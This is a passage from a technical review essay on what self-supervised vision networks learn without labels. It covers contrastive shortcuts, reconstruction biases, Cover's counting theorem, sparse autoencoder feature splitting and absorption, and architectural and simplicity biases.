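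In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues stamped a handwritten digit onto ImageNet photographs in nine places, so that it would survive cropping, and varied how many different digit images they used. With only a few, many photographs had the same stamp, so it was little help in matching two copies of the same photograph. As the number grew, linear classifiers became better at reading the digits and much worse at recognising the objects. The stamps made little difference to a network trained on the ImageNet labels, because the digits did not help predict those labels.

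In their most extreme test, Chen and colleagues added extra channels next to the red, green and blue ones. These held a random binary number that was the same in both copies of an image and that the alterations never changed. With only a few bits, the network failed to learn most of what it would otherwise have learned from the picture. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 images, the size of a large training batch, and once the number identifies a copy's partner, the network doesn't need the pixels to find it. Larger batches make the number less useful, but they found that the batch size would have to grow exponentially with the number of bits to compensate.

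A network that reads these bits has found a perfectly consistent way to divide the images, but the division is as meaningless to people as the green pixel task. The bits are artificial, but a date stamp or a camera sensor flaw could have a similar effect in real photographs if it survived the alterations.

When several cues are available, the network tends to learn the easiest one. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) describes tests on artificial images that vary in colour, texture and shape. When the partner of each copy was easy to pick out, the networks represented colour well but texture and shape badly. Colour was also the cue that a linear classifier could already read from an untrained network. Harder comparisons, in which the wrong answers look more like the right one, changed which cues the network learned, but neither of the two ways of adjusting the difficulty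 stopped some cues from suppressing others. This fits the results from EPFL, in which a search without recolouring also found colour.

Recolouring therefore addresses only one known shortcut, and *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) notes that an alteration can destroy the information needed to learn a feature. The paper also describes an earlier remedy that adds a second objective, reconstructing the input, but says this takes too much computation for systems on the scale of CLIP.

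### What reconstruction keeps

Reconstruction trains a network to compress an image into a representation and rebuild the pixels from it. The error is measured over every pixel, so learning just enough to tell the images apart is not sufficient. Chen and colleagues repeated the random-bit experiment with a variational autoencoder, a network of this kind, and the added bits did much less harm.

A pixel-by-pixel loss counts every pixel equally, whether or not it matters to people. Suppose the loss is the sum of squared errors in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network gets the brightness of an 8,000-pixel sky wrong by 0.1, the error is 8,000 × 0.1² = 80. If it leaves out a cat's whiskers, which cover 50 pixels and differ from the fur by 0.5, the error is 50 × 0.5² = 12.5. Training will correct the sky first, although the whiskers are far more useful for identifying what is in the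 picture.

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) reports this pattern in real images. The researchers split Tiny ImageNet photographs into the directions in which pixel values vary most across the dataset, roughly the broad patches of light and colour, and the directions in which they vary little. They trained classifiers on each part alone and found that the low-variance part remained useful for recognising objects, although it contributes little to the reconstruction error. An autoencoder learned the high-variance part first and reached the more useful low-variance part only if training went on long enough. This explains how a network can reconstruct images convincingly while its representation is still poor for classification, and why classification keeps improving long after the reconstructions look good.

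Colour covers the whole surface of an object, so an error in it affects many pixels. This may help explain why clusters from MAE, a reconstruction method, matched colour better than shape in the comparison by Vaze and colleagues, while clusters from DINOv2 matched shape.

The order of learning doesn't permanently limit what reconstruction can achieve. Networks like MAE do well on ImageNet after fine-tuning, which is further training on labels. *Learning by Reconstruction* identifies the type of damage the network has to repair as the main influence on whether its representation is useful for perception, and suggests trying new types. Hiding patches is one type, and people choose it much as they choose recolouring.

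Contrastive learning keeps whatever survives the alterations and helps to tell images apart, and may drop the rest. Reconstruction drops less but favours whatever covers the most pixels, so neither objective selects directly for human categories.

### A preference for groups of equal size

Contrastive losses have another preference that is easy to miss. Chen and colleagues split the standard loss into two parts:

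loss = alignment + λ × distribution

The alignment part pulls the copies of each image together. The distribution part spreads the representations evenly over a sphere, much like the uniformity loss in task discovery. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts.

Spreading representations evenly over the sphere favours divisions into equal groups. If a network places two equal groups at opposite ends of the sphere, two random images land at the same end half the time. If one group has 90% of the images, they land at the same end 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and the loss is higher because more unrelated images have the same representation. In a dataset with nine cars for every bird and equally many red and blue things, sorting by colour would give a lower loss than sorting by object, unless recolouring made colour unreliable. A network with more room could separate the birds as well,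 but fine distinctions among the cars would still reduce the loss more.

This preference for classes of equal size helps on CIFAR-10 because every class there has the same number of pictures. But most things that people have words for are not equally common. A person can notice one owl among a thousand sparrows without first splitting the sparrows into a hundred groups.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Chen and colleagues replaced the sphere with other targets, such as a cube or a bell-shaped distribution, and accuracy hardly changed as long as there was a deep projection head, a small extra network between the representation and the loss that researchers discard after training. Because of this head, the representation itself need not be as evenly spread as the loss requires. But their comparison used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the classes are equal or nearly equal in size,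 and all their targets spread the representations widely, so the results provide little evidence about datasets in which some categories are rare.

### How much human structure is already in the data?

Balanced classes are one example of how human choices influence a network without labels. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that such choices are common enough that "unlabelled" should not be taken to mean "without human supervision", and points to three of them.

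People choose which images go into a dataset. ImageNet, for example, is organised around categories from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. A network trained on ImageNet without the labels still learns from images that were chosen to fit those categories.

Photographers also decide what to put in the frame, so a centred object shows that somebody thought it was worth a picture. These regularities appear even without deliberate curation. In an ordinary web image search that Lao ran, the tigers mostly appeared centred and in standard poses, and many of the cups had their handles on the right.

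Finally, researchers choose what the network should ignore. Flipping an image left to right is harmless for most objects but can reverse the meaning of a road sign. Contrastive learning also treats each photograph as showing one thing, since any two crops count as a match. This is reasonable for a photograph of a single dog, but less so for a crowded street or a microscope slide.

Lao's main experimental evidence concerns the DINO family of self-supervised networks. He compares their linear-classifier accuracy on ImageNet with the amount of data they trained on. Accuracy rose with more data as long as the images centred on objects, but fell when the larger dataset included more generic images. He concludes that the training kept enforcing its assumptions on images where they no longer held.

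Another possible explanation is that the test favours networks trained on photographs of single objects, because ImageNet consists mostly of such photographs. The networks trained on generic images may have learned other things that ImageNet doesn't measure. A test on crowded scenes would help to show whether their representations are worse or suited to a different purpose.

Chen and colleagues also found evidence against the simplest version of the argument. They trained SimCLR on images with between one and sixteen handwritten digits scattered over a canvas, then tested it on single digits. Accuracy was 98.9% after training with either one or eight digits per image, and 96.4% with sixteen, when many of them overlapped. Contrastive learning can therefore work with many objects per image, at least when they are simple and of equal size. The earlier experiment, in which a large digit interfered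 with learning about a small one, suggests that unequal sizes are the greater problem. Real scenes contain many objects of different sizes, and photographs filled by a single object avoid this problem.

In the EPFL experiments, the original search and the SimCLR version both used CIFAR-10, a curated dataset, and yet the original search still found tasks based on colour. Curation makes human categories available in the images, but something else has to steer the network towards them. In the SimCLR version, this was a set of image alterations that people had also chosen. Lao similarly says that the supervision moves into the interaction between the dataset and the objective.

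### Does it matter what we call it?

Lao answers four objections. The first is that all learning involves human choices, since somebody has to build the camera and write the objective, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is mostly a matter of wording. He agrees that no system learns without assumptions, but thinks this is a reason to state them. The second is that assumptions are good when they fit the intended use, and that web photographs are useful precisely because people framed them well. He accepts this too, and asks only that researchers describe what their methods depend on.

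The third objection is that performance matters more than categories of method. Lao replies that we can't tell from a good score on one kind of data where a method will fail, but we might be able to tell from the method's assumptions. The last objection is that attention to assumptions could fragment the field and make methods harder to compare. He expects the opposite, because researchers could then compare methods that start from similar assumptions.

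The first objection is the most serious for the question of what networks discover. If every choice counts as supervision, we learn nothing by calling a category "human-supervised". But some choices restrict the possible divisions of the images more than others. Building a camera that records red, green and blue leaves nearly all of them open. In the example of cars and birds, recolouring removed six of the seven ways to sort the clusters into two groups. A label for every image would have picked out one directly. This suggests asking how many possible divisions a choice rules out, instead of whether a human made it.

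Pretraining affects what we can conclude when a method finds human categories without labels. Lao inspected all 287 papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in their titles at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and found that a growing share relied on pretrained networks. Many used the same few families, including DINO, MoCo and CLIP. If a method that uses CLIP groups dogs with dogs, the grouping may come from the captions in CLIP's training data and not from the new method. The same caution applies to TURTLE and the other fast searches that start from fixed representations.

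Lao proposes that authors disclose any earlier training, the source and filtering of their images, and the alterations they used. He also suggests testing a method with several kinds of pretrained network, such as contrastive and reconstructive ones. A category that appears with all of them is less likely to come from one objective, although it could still come from photographs they were all trained on.

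Some useful assumptions depend little on the choices of photographers or dataset designers. Lao mentions networks that learn depth from the geometry of a scene, and others that find objects because the parts of a thing move together and separately from the background. A parked car may be hard to separate from the road in a photograph, but when it drives off, its doors, wheels and windows all move while the road stays still. Nobody has to centre the car or decide that its colour doesn't matter. Motion won't supply every human category, since a car and a rolling barrel both move as single objects, but it can pick out objects people recognise, even in video that nobody has arranged around them.

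## How does the dimension of the representation change what is found?

A longer representation has room for more tasks, including more human-labelled ones and far more of every other kind. Atanov and colleagues ran their search on CIFAR-10 with representations of 8, 32 and 128 numbers. As the dimension rose, the discovered tasks looked less interpretable, but the closest matches to the human-labelled tasks improved.

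### Typical tasks and best matches

The first result comes mainly from judging pictures by eye. For each d, Atanov and colleagues displayed up to ten tasks with the highest agreement scores, using the images that the task network was most confident about. Nobody has repeated this with the kind of test that Laina and colleagues used, in which people learn a category from ten examples. The display covers all eight perpendicular boundaries at d = 8 but only ten of the 128 at d = 128, so a recognisable task with a middling agreement score would be missing at the larger size.

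They also used Sufficient Input Subsets, a method that looks for the smallest set of pixels from which the network gives the same answer as it does from the whole image. They marked the top 5% of pixels as ranked by the method, about 51 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image, and added up the marks over many images to make a heat map for each task. The marks were more localised at d = 8 and more scattered at d = 32, and there are no maps for d = 128. A network trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classes gave a roughly centred map, as expected, since the object is usually in the middle.

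These maps show where the important pixels are, but not how the network uses them. Scattered pixels are therefore weak evidence that people couldn't recognise a task. For example, anyone can tell a dark picture from a bright one, even though the pixels that reveal the difference could be anywhere.

The second result comes from the linear classifiers described earlier, so it doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. The classifiers search for the closest match to each human-labelled task. This match improved as d increased but stayed fairly low for most tasks.

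The displayed tasks are roughly typical of what the search produces, whereas the linear classifier finds the boundary that works best for one purpose. Enlarging the space can easily improve the best boundary while making the typical one stranger.

### Cover's count

A theorem about flat boundaries shows how quickly the space fills up. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a hyperplane through the origin can divide N points in a space of d dimensions. He assumed that the points are in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. The number of labellings is then

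C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

where "N−1 choose i" is the number of ways to pick i things out of N − 1. Swapping the two labels counts as a new labelling here, so the number of divisions is half as large.

In two dimensions, we can check the formula by rotating a line through the origin. Suppose ten points surround the origin, and every point on one side of the line gets the label 1. In a full turn, the line passes each point twice and changes one label each time, which gives 20 changes and so 20 labellings.

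Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the general formula by adding one point at a time. Take any labelling of the existing points. If some boundary gives that labelling and also passes through the new point, then tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can only go on one side. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the first case covers C(N, d−1) labellings, and

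C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

The same argument shows how often the labels of the existing points do not determine the label of a new one. The table gives both counts for ten points, which have 1,024 possible labellings.

| d | Labellings that a boundary can produce | Of these, labellings that leave an eleventh point undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| 3 | 92 | 20 (22%) |
| 5 | 512 | 260 (51%) |
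| 10 | 1,024 | 1,022 (99.8%) |

With ten dimensions, the representation allows every possible labelling of ten points, but those ten labels are almost no help in predicting the label of the next point. A representation with more dimensions therefore includes more of the tasks people want, but it takes more labelled examples to identify one of them.

For the 45,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the formula gives a number with 30 digits at d = 8, 111 digits at d = 32 and 378 digits at d = 128. These are upper limits for any one arrangement of the images, and even the largest is a tiny fraction of the 2⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. But there are only 511 ways to split the ten classes into two groups. Going from 8 to 128 dimensions can therefore add at most a few hundred of these groupings, along with vastly more labellings that don't follow the classes.

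An eight-dimensional encoder could allow nearly every human grouping of CIFAR-10, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain why those groupings were missing at d = 8. Suppose an encoder placed all the cats at one point, all the ships at another, and so on for the ten classes. The count for ten points would then apply to the classes, and eight dimensions would be enough for 1,004 of the 1,024 labellings, but the search didn't find such an encoder.

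As the dimension d rises, geometry also makes a typical task less like any particular human one. Suppose the images are spread evenly over a sphere and one boundary separates animals from vehicles perfectly. A second boundary chosen at random would agree with it on average on about 60% of the images at d = 8, 55% at d = 32 and 52% at d = 128, if two tasks that differ only by swapped labels count as the same. A perfect match exists in all three cases, but someone who looks at a few random tasks is less likely to see anything resembling it as d rises.

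### Is the better match a real recovery?

Some of the improvement would happen whatever the encoder had learned. A linear classifier on 128 numbers has 128 weights to adjust, so it can usually fit any set of labels better than one with eight. Atanov and colleagues don't report a control for this.

The classifier could fit chance patterns in the particular images. Cover showed that a boundary in d dimensions has an even chance of fitting random labels perfectly on 2d points, which is 256 images at d = 128. With 45,000 images this is much less of a problem. By a rough estimate, the classifier would match random labels on about 52% of them, far below the matches for human-labelled tasks. Measuring the match on images that the classifier wasn't fitted to would remove this effect.

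That check would not rule out another explanation. Almost any measurement of a photograph, such as the amount of blue near the top, carries a little information about whether it shows a ship, and 128 measurements carry more than eight do. The match on new images could therefore rise with d even if the search had no tendency to find human categories.

A better control would fit the same classifiers to representations from an untrained encoder at each of the three sizes. Testing labels from other untrained networks would also help, since these tasks have high agreement scores but no human meaning. If the match with human-labelled tasks rose faster with dimension than the match in these comparisons, the larger search would be recovering something specific to human tasks, whereas a similar rise in all of them would mean that the extra dimensions just make every reasonably simple task easier to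 approximate.

### Clusters that a network cannot split

Cover's count gives how many divisions d numbers can hold, but which ones a network learns depends on its training and architecture. Earlier theory of contrastive learning uses the positive-pair graph, which joins altered copies of the same photograph, and requires the representation to have at least as many dimensions as the graph has clusters. That number could be huge, because if the alterations never turn a standing bulldog into a sitting one, or a lawn into a carpet, every combination of breed, pose and background may be its own cluster. Yet representations of modest size work well in practice.

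HaoChen and Ma explain this by considering what the network can compute. They call a cluster implementable if some network of the chosen architecture can output exactly 1 on it and 0 everywhere else. A set of clusters is minimal if the architecture can't split any of them further into well-separated parts. The graph may contain thousands of natural clusters, but if the network can separate only ten groups of them, those ten groups are the minimal implementable clusters, and a representation with ten dimensions is enough.

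To measure how well a function g splits a cluster, they use the ratio

Q(g) = E[ (g(x) − g(x⁺))² ] / E[ (g(x) − g(x′))² ]

where x and x⁺ are copies of the same photograph, x′ is a random member of the cluster, and all three lie inside the cluster. If g gives different values to two halves with no connection between them, the top of the fraction is zero and so is Q. If g can only vary by giving different values to copies of the same photograph, Q is large.

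Their first theorem assumes the following about m clusters:

- Two copies of one photograph fall into different clusters with probability at most α.
- All the items in a cluster have the same human label.
- Some network of the chosen architecture can output the cluster of every item, as a list with a 1 in one place and 0s elsewhere.
- No output of the network, or weighted sum of its outputs, splits any cluster with a Q below β.

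There is also a technical condition about rescaling the outputs, and the loss must put enough weight on keeping them varied. If the representation has exactly k = m numbers, there is then a linear classifier with

average squared error ≤ (α / β) × P_max / (P_min − α)

P_max and P_min are the shares of the data in the largest and smallest clusters. The error is the squared distance between the classifier's output and a list with a 1 for the correct label and 0s for the rest.

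With ten equal clusters, for example, both shares are 0.1. If α = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the bound is 0.02 × 0.1/0.09, or about 0.022. Each wrong label implies a squared error of at least one half, so the classifier mislabels at most about 4.4% of the items. If the network could nearly split a cluster, with β = 0.01, the bound would be about 1.1, which is useless because a classifier that always outputs zeros has an error of 1.

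As with the earlier theory, the guarantee would hold equally for a senseless labelling that fitted the clusters.

### When a weaker network needs far fewer numbers

HaoChen and Ma illustrate the effect with an example from earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues. Here each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and its representation is a list of k numbers. The alterations leave the first s numbers of the input alone and multiply each of the others by a random factor between one half and 1. The label is the sign of one of the first s numbers.

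If the network is linear, each of its outputs is a weighted sum of the input numbers. Any output that gives weight to one of the shrinking numbers will differ between two copies of the same input. To make the copies match, the network has to give those numbers zero weight, and with k = s it keeps exactly the first s numbers. A linear classifier can then predict the label without error.

An unrestricted network can match the copies without ignoring anything, because shrinking a number never changes its sign. It can recover every sign, so each of the 2ᵈ possible inputs forms its own cluster. The loss does not favour the signs that matter. HaoChen and Ma show that for any k up to 2ᵈ⁻¹, some unrestricted network minimises the loss even though its output contains no information about the label.

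With d = 20 and s = 3, the linear network needs a representation of three numbers, while the unrestricted one can fail with as many as 524,288. It doesn't always fail, since other networks with the same perfect loss do record the label. The theorem doesn't cover which of these networks training would reach, and the loss gives no reason to expect one that records the label.

This example needs a more general theorem than the one above. The three protected numbers have 2³ = 8 combinations, and each combination is a cluster, so the first theorem would require eight dimensions. The general version counts independent outputs instead of clusters, so it requires only three. Three dimensions are enough because the linear network only has to handle labels that depend on one protected number. A network with ReLU needs 2ˢ dimensions in this setting, but a linear classifier on its representation can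 then learn any labelling based on the protected numbers.

### What fills the extra numbers

One might expect that giving a network more numbers than it needs would do no harm, since it could leave the rest blank. The loss that HaoChen and Ma study doesn't allow this:

L(f) = E[ ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² ] + λ · ‖ E[ f(x) f(x)ᵀ ] − I ‖²

The first part of the loss makes the representations of copies of the same photograph similar. The second part takes the average product of every pair of numbers in the representation. It penalises any difference from 1 when a number is multiplied by itself, and from 0 when it is multiplied by another. A number that is always zero or duplicates another therefore raises the loss, so each extra number must hold something new.

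If the representation has more places than the network has outputs that stay the same across copies, training fills the remaining places with worse outputs, which HaoChen and Ma call "wrong features". These can also displace the right ones. Suppose a small network can compute one ideal output, for which copies never differ, but then has so little capacity left that the best available second output has a penalty of 1. It could instead compute two mediocre outputs with a penalty of 0.4 each. Training would select the ideal output if there were one place to fill, but with two places it would drop the ideal output for the mediocre pair, because the total penalty would be 0.8 instead of 1. HaoChen and Ma's theorems therefore require k to equal m, and they leave larger representations as an open question.

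They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by training networks with different numbers of outputs, m, and measuring how much the outputs still differed between copies of the same image. They rescaled the outputs so that totals for different m are comparable. A score of 0 means that copies always match, and unrelated images would score about 2. For each m they tried nine values of λ and kept the lowest score. These are the results for ResNet-18:

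| Number of outputs, m | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining difference between copies | 0.131 | 0.166 | 0.224 | 0.521 |

HaoChen and Ma conclude that the network can divide the images fairly well into ten clusters but has no good way to divide them into 300. They rightly call this test a crude substitute for checking whether clusters can be split. The score should rise with m for any network, because the best outputs come first and each further one is no better. So only the size of the jump between 100 and 300 supports the theory, and even that may partly reflect how hard it is to train 300 uncorrelated outputs. The test also doesn't check whether the ten clusters are the ten human classes.

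Task discovery puts a similar pressure on its encoder, since the uniformity loss spreads the images in all d directions. The ten CIFAR-10 classes can supply only nine uncorrelated directions, because nine of the yes-or-no class labels determine the tenth. At d = 8, the representation could in principle record only the class. At d = 32, at least 23 directions must depend on something else, and at d = 128 at least 119 must. People could recognise some of these, such as colour or background, but 32-by-32 photographs differ in a limited number of obvious ways. This may be why the tasks looked stranger as d rose.

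### Dimensional collapse

A representation with 128 numbers doesn't always use 128 dimensions. In dimensional collapse, the representations lie in, or very near, a flat part of the space with fewer dimensions, so some of the numbers are combinations of others. In the simplest case, a representation has two numbers and the second always equals the first, so all the points lie on one line and every boundary through the origin divides them the same way.

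Cover's count assumes that the points are in general position, and collapse breaks this assumption. If ten points in a ten-dimensional space lie in a plane through the origin, the boundaries can produce at most 20 labellings instead of 1,024. Comparing two values of d is therefore informative only if the longer representation uses its extra dimensions.

The second part of HaoChen and Ma's loss discourages collapse. If two numbers in the representation are identical and have an average square of 1, their product averages 1, while the target is 0. The loss counts this product twice, once in each order, so the penalty is 1² + 1² = 2. The uniformity loss in task discovery has a similar effect, and there is indirect evidence that it worked at d = 32. The 32 tasks from perpendicular boundaries had an average similarity of 0.51. If the images had occupied only eight of the 32 dimensions, many of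 those boundaries would have divided them in related ways, and the average would have been closer to 0.6.

Avoiding collapse doesn't make the added directions meaningful, because random noise would also fill all 128 dimensions and no one could learn a category from it.

### Wider dictionaries split and absorb concepts

More recent evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, the networks that rewrite a representation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number, called a unit, is in effect a discovered yes-or-no category, and the number of units is the width of the dictionary. Like d, width limits how many categories a method can find, but an autoencoder has one direction for each category, whereas task discovery counts any boundary in the space.

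In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders, from 768 to 98,304 units wide, trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The second-narrowest had 1,536 units, and 657 of them had no close match in the narrowest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such units to the narrower autoencoder tended to improve its reconstruction of the original representation, so the narrower autoencoder had been missing information.

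The categories also became much narrower. GPT-2 reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest dictionary had 128 times as many units as the smallest, but the average number active per token rose only from 35 to 44. The average unit was therefore active on about one token in 22 in the smallest dictionary and about one in 2,200 in the largest.

Some of this narrowing comes from splitting, in which several specific units replace a general one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation unit that splits into units for question marks, full stops and commas.

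*Tree SAE* (2026) reports that widening the dictionary makes feature splitting worse, where a general feature such as "punctuation" breaks into narrower ones such as "comma". This may not make the features much harder for people to recognise, since "comma" is as easy to recognise as "punctuation".

Wider dictionaries can also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary needs only six units to cover these, one for each colour and each shape, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine units, one for each combination, it activates only one. Training penalises activity, so it favours the nine combinations, although they contain no new information. To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 units of a dictionary. This autoencoder split a unit for Albert Einstein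 into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E.

Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a unit that seemed to represent "starts with S" but stayed inactive on the word "short". A separate unit for "short" was active instead, and it also carried the information about the first letter. When they removed that information from the "short" unit, switching the unit off no longer significantly affected the model's spelling of the word.

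The penalty on activity explains this too. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and "short" never occurs without "starts with S". With one unit for each concept, the word "short" activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If one unit points along the sum of the two directions, that unit alone can represent the word at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty. In a simulation with four concepts, Chanin and colleagues found that the autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only with another.

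One study found absorption in every autoencoder tested on language models, at a rate that rose with both width and sparsity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, puts the average rate at up to about 0.35. The survey also describes a complementary error in narrow dictionaries, so reducing the width isn't a simple remedy. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others".

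A category with such gaps is a particular problem for people. Someone who studied typical examples would learn "starts with S" and wrongly expect the unit to respond to "short", because nothing in the examples indicates the exception. The name fits almost everything the unit responds to, so the error only shows up when testing words that start with S but don't activate the unit.

Good reconstruction doesn't rule out these faults. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) used artificial data built from a known dictionary, so that the results could be checked against it. In 200 training runs, the autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary, and few individual units matched its entries. Since neither reconstruction nor size identifies the right set of categories, Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths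 and choosing the one that suits the task.

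## Which architectures and built-in constraints favour human concepts?

Network architectures differ a good deal in the tasks they generalise on, but much of the difference does not show up on human-labelled tasks. Atanov and colleagues ran their search separately for three architectures, then computed every task's agreement score on all three.

- ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image.
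- The multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer, and nothing in its design marks which pixels are neighbours.
- The vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and repeatedly updates the representation of each patch using those of the others.

On the human-labelled tasks, the scores of ResNet-18 and the MLP correlated at 0.8, which suggests that the same tasks are easy for both. When the researchers added the 32 tasks discovered with ResNet-18, the correlation fell to 0.17. The MLP and the ViT resembled each other much more closely across all groups of tasks.

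The human tasks don't show this because they are all splits of the same ten classes. A split that separates cats from dogs is probably harder for any architecture than one that keeps them together, so the architectures' scores rise and fall together. The search was not limited to splits of these classes, and it selected tasks only for high agreement between ResNets.

That selection alone lowers the correlation. The added tasks all have high ResNet-18 scores, so those scores hardly vary among them, while their MLP scores can take any value. The 0.17 therefore describes this mixture of tasks and isn't an estimate for learnable tasks in general. But it does show that two networks can give similar results on human benchmarks and still generalise on different tasks.

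ResNet-18 also had higher agreement on the human tasks than the other two, as expected of a convolutional network on a small image dataset. Its discovered tasks scored about as high, so its higher agreement doesn't reflect a preference for human concepts.

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared networks with three sets of human similarity judgements. The networks' architecture and size had essentially no effect on how well they matched the judgements, while the training data and the objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

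*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) reports a different result for size. It tested how well 86 representations predicted people's choices in two image-based learning tasks. Larger networks did better, as did networks whose representations occupied fewer dimensions. The two studies measure different things, and a network can match people on one measure but not another. Results on these learning tasks had a strong negative relationship with results on ClickMe, a dataset that tests pixel-level alignment.

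How closely a network matches people also depends on which layer is examined. According to *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, every convolutional network tested matched people best in its final layer, whereas ViTs trained on images with text did so in their middle layers. Comparing only final layers would therefore underrate those ViTs.

Networks with very different designs also have a lot in common. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that keeping fewer than ten of each network's most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human brain activity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares 435 pairs of networks and reports that representations were more similar when both networks had trained on a lot of data.

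### One objective, different architectures

Architecture matters more when the training objective allows many solutions. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) used contrastive learning on CIFAR-10 to train a ResNet and two patch-based models, a ViT and MLP-Mixer. The three behaved similarly with SimCLR's full set of image alterations, but differed more without random cropping and flipping.

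The researchers then added a few "hash pixels" with pseudo-random values to every image. A person would hardly notice them, but they guaranteed that altered copies of different images were never identical. The ViT and MLP-Mixer reached a much lower contrastive loss than the ResNet, but linear classifiers on their representations did little better than guessing. Classifiers on the ResNet's representations did about as well as before, although its loss was far from the minimum.

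Shuffling representations between images shows how a network can do so well on the objective and learn nothing useful. Suppose that copies of different images never coincide, and that one network has a good representation. A second network could give all the copies of one cat image the representation that the first gives to a ship, give the ship's copies the representation of a dog, and so on through the dataset. The copies of each image still match and the set of representations is the same, so the loss doesn't change. But images of the same class are no longer near each other. Saunshi and colleagues prove that when the representation has few dimensions compared with the number of images, some solution of this kind has the lowest possible loss and still leaves a linear classifier close to chance.

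Ordinary alterations come close to meeting the condition. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of the same class an altered copy came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. This means that altered copies of two different cats, for example, almost never coincide. The architecture and the training algorithm must therefore account for some of what the earlier theory attributed to overlaps between copies.

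The ResNet's bias is a preference, not a restriction. The green pixel task showed that ResNet-18 can use a single pixel when the labels require it. Saunshi and colleagues also got a ResNet to reach a low loss with poor accuracy by changing the training procedure and slightly modifying the network.

They found similar differences with text. They trained three models on news articles and tested whether linear classifiers could identify which of four topics each article covered. The simplest model averaged the representations of an article's words, ignoring their order. It was right about 90% of the time with all four kinds of alteration, despite a somewhat higher contrastive loss. When the alteration deleted 30% of the words, a transformer reached a very low loss but failed to separate the topics.

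A less flexible model has fewer ways to match copies, and so fewer bad solutions. In the example with lists of 1s and −1s, which HaoChen and Ma later analysed, a linear network reached 99.5% accuracy and a more flexible one 74.1%. But a restriction helps only if it fits the categories people want. Word order hardly matters for the topic of an article, but a model that ignores it can't tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

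### Simplicity bias

The best-studied preference of neural networks is simplicity bias, the tendency to fit data with simple functions. Researchers have to define "simple" before they can measure it. One definition that Teney and colleagues used in 2024 breaks a function into waves and takes their average frequency, weighted by strength:

C(f) = Σ s(k) · k / Σ s(k)

Here s(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. A function with strength 0.9 at frequency 1 and 0.1 at frequency 10 has a complexity of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. With the strengths swapped, the complexity is 9.1. The first function changes slowly as the input changes, and the second changes abruptly. Two other measures, based on polynomials and on compression, gave closely correlated results.

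ReLU and residual connections keep an untrained network's function simple. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard range, stops larger weights from making the function more complex. Multiplying internal numbers together, as transformers do in their attention layers, raises complexity, and making the layers wider doesn't affect it.

A preference for simple functions would explain why networks agree on labels that come from an untrained network. If few simple functions fit all 45,000 labels, two networks with this preference will learn similar ones. No simple function fits coin-toss labels, so each network learns one of countless complicated functions, and two networks are unlikely to learn the same one.

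The bias also determines where networks fail. Teney and colleagues gave networks lists of whole numbers, with labels that depended on the remainder after dividing the sum by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label switch more often as the sum grows. A ReLU network fit the training examples in all three versions but generalised only with a divisor of 10. Some networks with other components generalised on all three, once the researchers tuned them towards higher complexity.

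A later paper by Teney, Jiang and colleagues, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), searched for the best bias for each dataset by replacing ReLU with an adjustable curve. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop changed the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. Task discovery also uses an inner and an outer loop, but its outer loop adjusts the labels.

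In image classification, the search found little to improve. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth variant very similar to one already in common use. On 16 tabular datasets, the ReLU networks mostly did worse than decision trees, and the learned curves closed the gap by allowing more complex functions. Teney and colleagues attribute the difference to how labels change with the input. In a table, a small change such as moving to the next day of the week can change the answer completely, whereas similar pictures usually have the same label.

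Their image networks were small MLPs, so the finding may not hold in detail for larger networks. But it suggests why networks generalise on human-labelled image tasks at all. People tend to give similar pictures the same label, and so does a simple function. A bias towards simple functions rules out random labels, but it doesn't distinguish human categories from other tasks that give similar pictures the same label.

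### Simple for a network and simple for a person

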